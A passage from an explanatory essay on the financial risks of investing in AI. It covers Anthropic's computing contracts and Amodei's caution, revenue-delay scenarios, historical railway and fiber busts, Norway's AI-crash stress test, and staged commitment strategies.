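|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing contracts | Revenue well above $117 billion a year | 2028–30 |
| Anthropic shares at the May valuation | Revenue of $345–450 billion a year | 2030 |
| American AI investment, for a 10% return | Revenue of $3.55 trillion a year | 2032 |
| Nvidia shares | Productivity growth of 3–5% a year | 2036 |

Revenue of $3.55 trillion would be about 3 percent of the world's current output, so most investors could do well even if people still do most of the work, as long as AI earns that much soon. The economist Diane Coyle told Eisenhammer that earlier revolutionary technologies usually took 10 to 50 years to affect productivity, which would be too late for every row of the table. But AI companies can earn revenue before their customers become more productive.

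### Short-lived chips in long-lived buildings

Technology companies generally spread the cost of AI chips over about five or six years, because newer chips soon do the same work more cheaply. Other commitments last much longer:

| Commitment starting in 2026 | Typical length | Ends around |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 5–6 years | 2032 |
| Venture fund | 10 years, often extended | 2036 |
| Anthropic's longest contracts | 19 years | 2045 |
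| Longest data center leases | 30 years | 2056 |
| Data center building or gas power plant | 30–40 years | 2056–66 |
| Wait for Fifth Era's end state | 74 years | 2100 |

Today's chips have to pay for themselves long before the dates most forecasts give for an autonomous economy. Anyone who wanted to own computing power until 2100 would have to replace the chips about a dozen times. A power plant built now could still be running in 2060, but its owner isn't relying on an autonomous economy, since homes and factories will buy the electricity in the meantime.

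A 30-year data center lease is riskier because the tenant commits to pay for space through five or six generations of chips without knowing whether it will want the later ones.

### Why Amodei didn't buy more

Dario Amodei expects very capable AI within a few years, but he has deliberately bought less computing power than that belief might seem to justify. In February 2026, he explained to Patel that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. He thought there was about an even chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or possibly five.

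Data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic has to decide how much to buy before it knows its revenue. At the start of 2026 its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could then afford $1 trillion of computing a year, or a commitment of $5 trillion over a five-year contract. But if it made that commitment and revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. Growth of fivefold a year, or tenfold growth that came a year late, would also bankrupt it.

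Patel found this hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecasts. He argued that if the geniuses were about to arrive, they could start companies or improve the next AI model, so a rival that bought more computing would pull ahead. Amodei answered that extra computing brings diminishing returns in research, and that the rival might go bankrupt before it pulled ahead. He added that the world couldn't supply $10 trillion of computing by mid-2027 at any price.

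Amodei's answer is convincing for a company that depends on one product. It is weaker for Alphabet, which could lose money on AI for years and support itself with advertising revenue. Patel's objection also shows why Anthropic's purchases are weak evidence of what Amodei believes about the technology. A company that expects AGI in 2028 and one that expects it in 2033 might sensibly sign similar contracts if neither could survive being wrong.

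So far, Anthropic's revenue has grown about as fast as Amodei was afraid to count on. Another quarter of 47 percent growth would bring it to about $100 billion a year by the end of 2026. Anthropic ran short of computing power and bought more on short-term contracts, which it says cost "significantly more" than long-term ones. Nolan reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, and that it blamed the loss mainly on this expensive capacity.

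The loss overstates the cost of Amodei's caution, because it includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic's operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent, a drop worth about $700 million a quarter. That is a large but survivable amount, whereas by Amodei's account the company could not have survived buying too much.

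### When revenue is a year or two late

A company can be right about the technology and still fail. Suppose it signs a contract to pay $10 billion a year for computing from 2028 to 2032. It expects customer revenue, after other costs, of $6 billion in 2028, $12 billion in 2029 and $18 billion in each of the next three years. It gets $3 billion a year until this growth begins.

| Growth begins | Most cash the company needs | Total gain or loss over five years |
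|---|---|---|
| On time | $4 billion | +$22 billion |
| One year late | $11 billion | +$7 billion |
| Two years late | $18 billion | −$8 billion |

A startup with $5 billion in the bank can survive if revenue arrives on time. If revenue is a year late, the startup runs out of money in 2028, although the contract would have made a profit by 2032. A startup with $12 billion could survive one year's delay but not two. A company with $20 billion of yearly profit from other products can survive every case in the table, and it could buy the startup's equipment cheaply in 2029.

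Lenders might keep the startup alive if they were sure that revenue was only late, but in 2028 they would find it hard to tell a delay from a permanent shortfall. They may also worry that the startup's customers can leave while its payments are fixed. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes the same mismatch at Anthropic. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the next year's payments twice.

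Failure would also spread to companies that appear able to wait out a delay. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company owes about $35 billion, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, the chips could go to another customer, but few customers would want them if the whole industry were delayed. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that because of such borrowing, even modest delays can cause much larger losses.

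The tech giants also have less spare cash flow than they used to. Stanciuc reports that Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in, and that Oracle, which reached that point first, doesn't expect to return to positive cash flow until 2028.

### Fifth Era's order of investment

Fifth Era is starting with the part of the economy it expects to change first, which makes it less dependent on a distant date. Its letter lists three areas for investment. The first is software that combines AI agents, the internet and blockchain (shared digital records that let people trade tokens without a bank). The second is energy, computing and raw materials, which Mechigian expects to become scarce as intelligence becomes abundant. The third is systems for holding, trading and distributing ownership of the machines.

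The three areas depend on the date in different ways:

| Area | Full autonomy by 2035 | By 2060 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and agents | Very large gains, perhaps at a few companies | Good for companies that earn money along the way | Still useful, but today's prices may be too high |
| Blockchain | Depends on whether agents use tokens | The same | The same |
| Energy and materials | Existing plants gain; some new ones open too late | Good | Fairly safe, because other customers exist |
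| Chips and data centers | Strong demand | Owners must keep replacing chips | Heavy losses if companies have overbuilt |
| Ownership systems | Urgent, but governments may provide them | Today's companies are probably too early | Existing exchanges are enough |

Software is a sensible place to start, because a bookkeeping agent can earn money in 2028 whether or not the economy is fully autonomous in 2060. Blockchain is a separate bet, although Fifth Era treats the two as one. An AI agent can pay by card or bank transfer, just as a company's software does today. Manidis and Roberts predict that AI will create almost unlimited demand for stablecoins, which are tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. If they are right, blockchain companies could do well, but software could run most of the economy without them.

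Fifth Era has a strong interest in the combination because its two investment strategies are AI Access and Blockchain Coinvestors, and its third area would also create more demand for blockchain. The firm has invested in more than 1,500 companies and projects, including over 80 that reached valuations of $1 billion. This record shows that it has wide access to startups, but not what its clients earned.

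The case for investing in scarce resources has a gap too. If five rival blocs each build their own supply, as Mechigian expects, companies that make turbines or chipmaking equipment can sell to all five. But if every bloc built for the most optimistic forecast, the owners of the finished plants would compete with a lot of spare capacity.

Ownership systems depend most on politics. If voters decide that everyone should receive a share of what machines produce, a tax office can send the payments without a new exchange. A private company would profit only if governments chose to distribute tradable shares and let it run the market.

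Manidis and Roberts would put less money into the companies that build AI and more into whoever controls access to customers. They expect new models to become commodities within months, and point out that the great railroad fortunes went to people who never built a locomotive. This is a useful warning against assuming that the inventors will keep the profits, but hard to act on. By their own account, even Warren Buffett wrongly thought newspapers held such a position. He kept buying them until 2012 and sold them all in 2020 for less than half what he had paid.

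### Investors who were right about railways and fiber

Shares in British railways fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850, while the companies were opening thousands of miles of track. Passengers and factories benefited for generations, but many investors who bought at the height of the boom lost money.

Telecom investors did worse. Global Crossing laid fiber-optic cables around the world in the late 1990s and filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Its shareholders lost everything, and a Singapore company bought 61.5 percent of the reorganized business for $250 million. The Nasdaq index, which included many internet and telecom companies, fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015, even though internet use grew throughout that period.

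Mechigian expects software to spread quickly partly because of the fiber from that boom, but the investors who paid for it got little of the benefit. If AI follows the same pattern, today's data centers could help create an autonomous economy and still be a poor investment for the people who financed them.

Overbuilding and debt explain many of these losses, but share prices can also fall when a technology succeeds. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi build a model in which this happens even with rational investors. At first the new technology is small, so investors would lose little of their total wealth if it failed, and they don't demand much extra return for the risk. Nobody knows how productive it will be, and the chance of an enormous success pushes up the share price.

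Once wide adoption becomes likely, the whole economy starts to depend on the technology. Investors can no longer avoid the risk by owning other companies, so they demand a higher return, which lowers share prices.

For example, suppose a share will pay a dividend of $4 next year. If investors expect dividends to grow by 4 percent a year and require a return of 7 percent, the share is worth $4 ÷ (0.07 − 0.04), or $133. Good news then raises expected growth to 5 percent, but the required return rises to 9 percent because everyone now depends on the technology. The share's value falls by a quarter, to $4 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05), or $100, even though the company's prospects have improved.

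Pastor and Veronesi found patterns like these in American railroad shares before the Civil War and in internet shares around 2000. Their model predicts larger rises and falls for technologies that are very uncertain and spread quickly, which describes AI well. But investors can't use it to sell at the top, because in the model nobody knows at the peak whether the next news will make wide adoption more or less likely. A crash in AI shares in 2028 would therefore be poor evidence that an autonomous economy was further away.

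### How Norway's fund tests for an AI crash

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has published an estimate of what an AI crash might cost it. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* describes a scenario in which spending on AI fails to make companies more productive. Analysts estimate how this would change dividends, inflation, interest rates and the extra return investors demand for risk, then use those estimates to revalue everything the fund owned at the end of 2025.

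| Holding | Change in an AI crash |
|---|---|
| Shares | −53% |
| Real assets, such as buildings | −16% |
| Bonds | +10% |
| Whole fund | −35% |

In the crash scenario, the fund would lose 7.4 trillion of its 21.3 trillion kroner, or about 35 percent, compared with about 30 percent in a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis. In the previous test, the same kind of crash reduced the value of shares by 29 percent, according to AsianInvestor's *World's largest SWF maintains tech stance despite DeepSeek AI shock*. The managers made the scenario harsher because AI spending had grown and more of the market's value depended on a few companies.

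AsianInvestor reports that the fund kept its technology holdings after the earlier test. Keeping them can be reasonable for an owner with no debts and no deadline to sell. A 35 percent loss would be serious, but the fund could wait for shares to recover, which the startup with $5 billion in the bank could not do.

Bonds help in this scenario because the test assumes that central banks would cut interest rates, but not in the fund's worst scenario, in which the world splits into rival economic blocs and the fund loses 37 percent. Mechigian expects a similar split and presents it as an opportunity. Both could be right, since a firm that sells chips to each bloc may prosper while a fund that owns thousands of ordinary companies suffers. Norway's managers add that the split would be worse if it also damaged returns on AI investment.

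The test does not include a scenario in which AI succeeds quickly. It covers only the short to medium term and excludes events that the managers consider very unlikely. A test of fast automation might give a misleadingly optimistic result. With about 70 percent of the fund in shares and 27 percent in bonds, a 50 percent rise in shares and a 20 percent fall in bonds would increase its value by about 30 percent. But the fund helps pay for Norway's public spending, as do taxes on wages. If automation sharply reduced wages, the country might need more from the fund than the 30 percent gain could provide.

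### Committing in stages

Most of these investors can limit the damage from a wrong date by committing some of the money later. The startup in the earlier example could sign a firm contract for half of the computing power and rent the rest when customers arrive, even at twice the price:

| Growth begins | All under contract: gain or loss | Half under contract: gain | Half under contract: most cash needed |
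|---|---|---|---|
| On time | +$22 billion | +$13.7 billion | None |
| One year late | +$7 billion | +$8.7 billion | $2 billion |
| Two years late | −$8 billion | +$3.7 billion | $4 billion |

With $5 billion in the bank, the startup now survives a two-year delay. If the three cases are equally likely, the smaller contract also earns more on average, $8.7 billion compared with $7 billion for the full contract. If growth has a 60 percent chance of arriving on time and each delay has a 20 percent chance, the full contract earns more on average, $13 billion compared with $10.7 billion, but only for a company with enough money to survive the delays.

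A company that relies entirely on flexible contracts could lose its computing power just as the autonomous economy begins to arrive. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and capefearadvisors notes that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore leave if demand disappoints, but SpaceX can also take the capacity back when it is most valuable.

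Data center builders can also spend in stages, starting with the parts of a project that last longest. Land, permits and a grid connection take years to obtain and keep much of their value. Chips are usually the largest cost and go out of date fastest, so a builder can secure the site now and order the chips once customers have signed up. If AI demand never appears, the builder may be able to sell the site, with its grid connection, to another industry.

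An investor with $10 million for venture funds can commit $2 million to a new fund each year for five years. She should decide in advance what would change the later amounts, because evidence is easy to reinterpret once money is at stake. For software funds, she might double the next commitment if revenue per worker rises quickly outside the technology industry, and skip a year if it stays flat while AI test scores rise. For robot makers, she might wait until yearly robot installations have grown by 30 percent two years in a row. Share prices alone are a bad trigger, because she would buy more as shares became more expensive.
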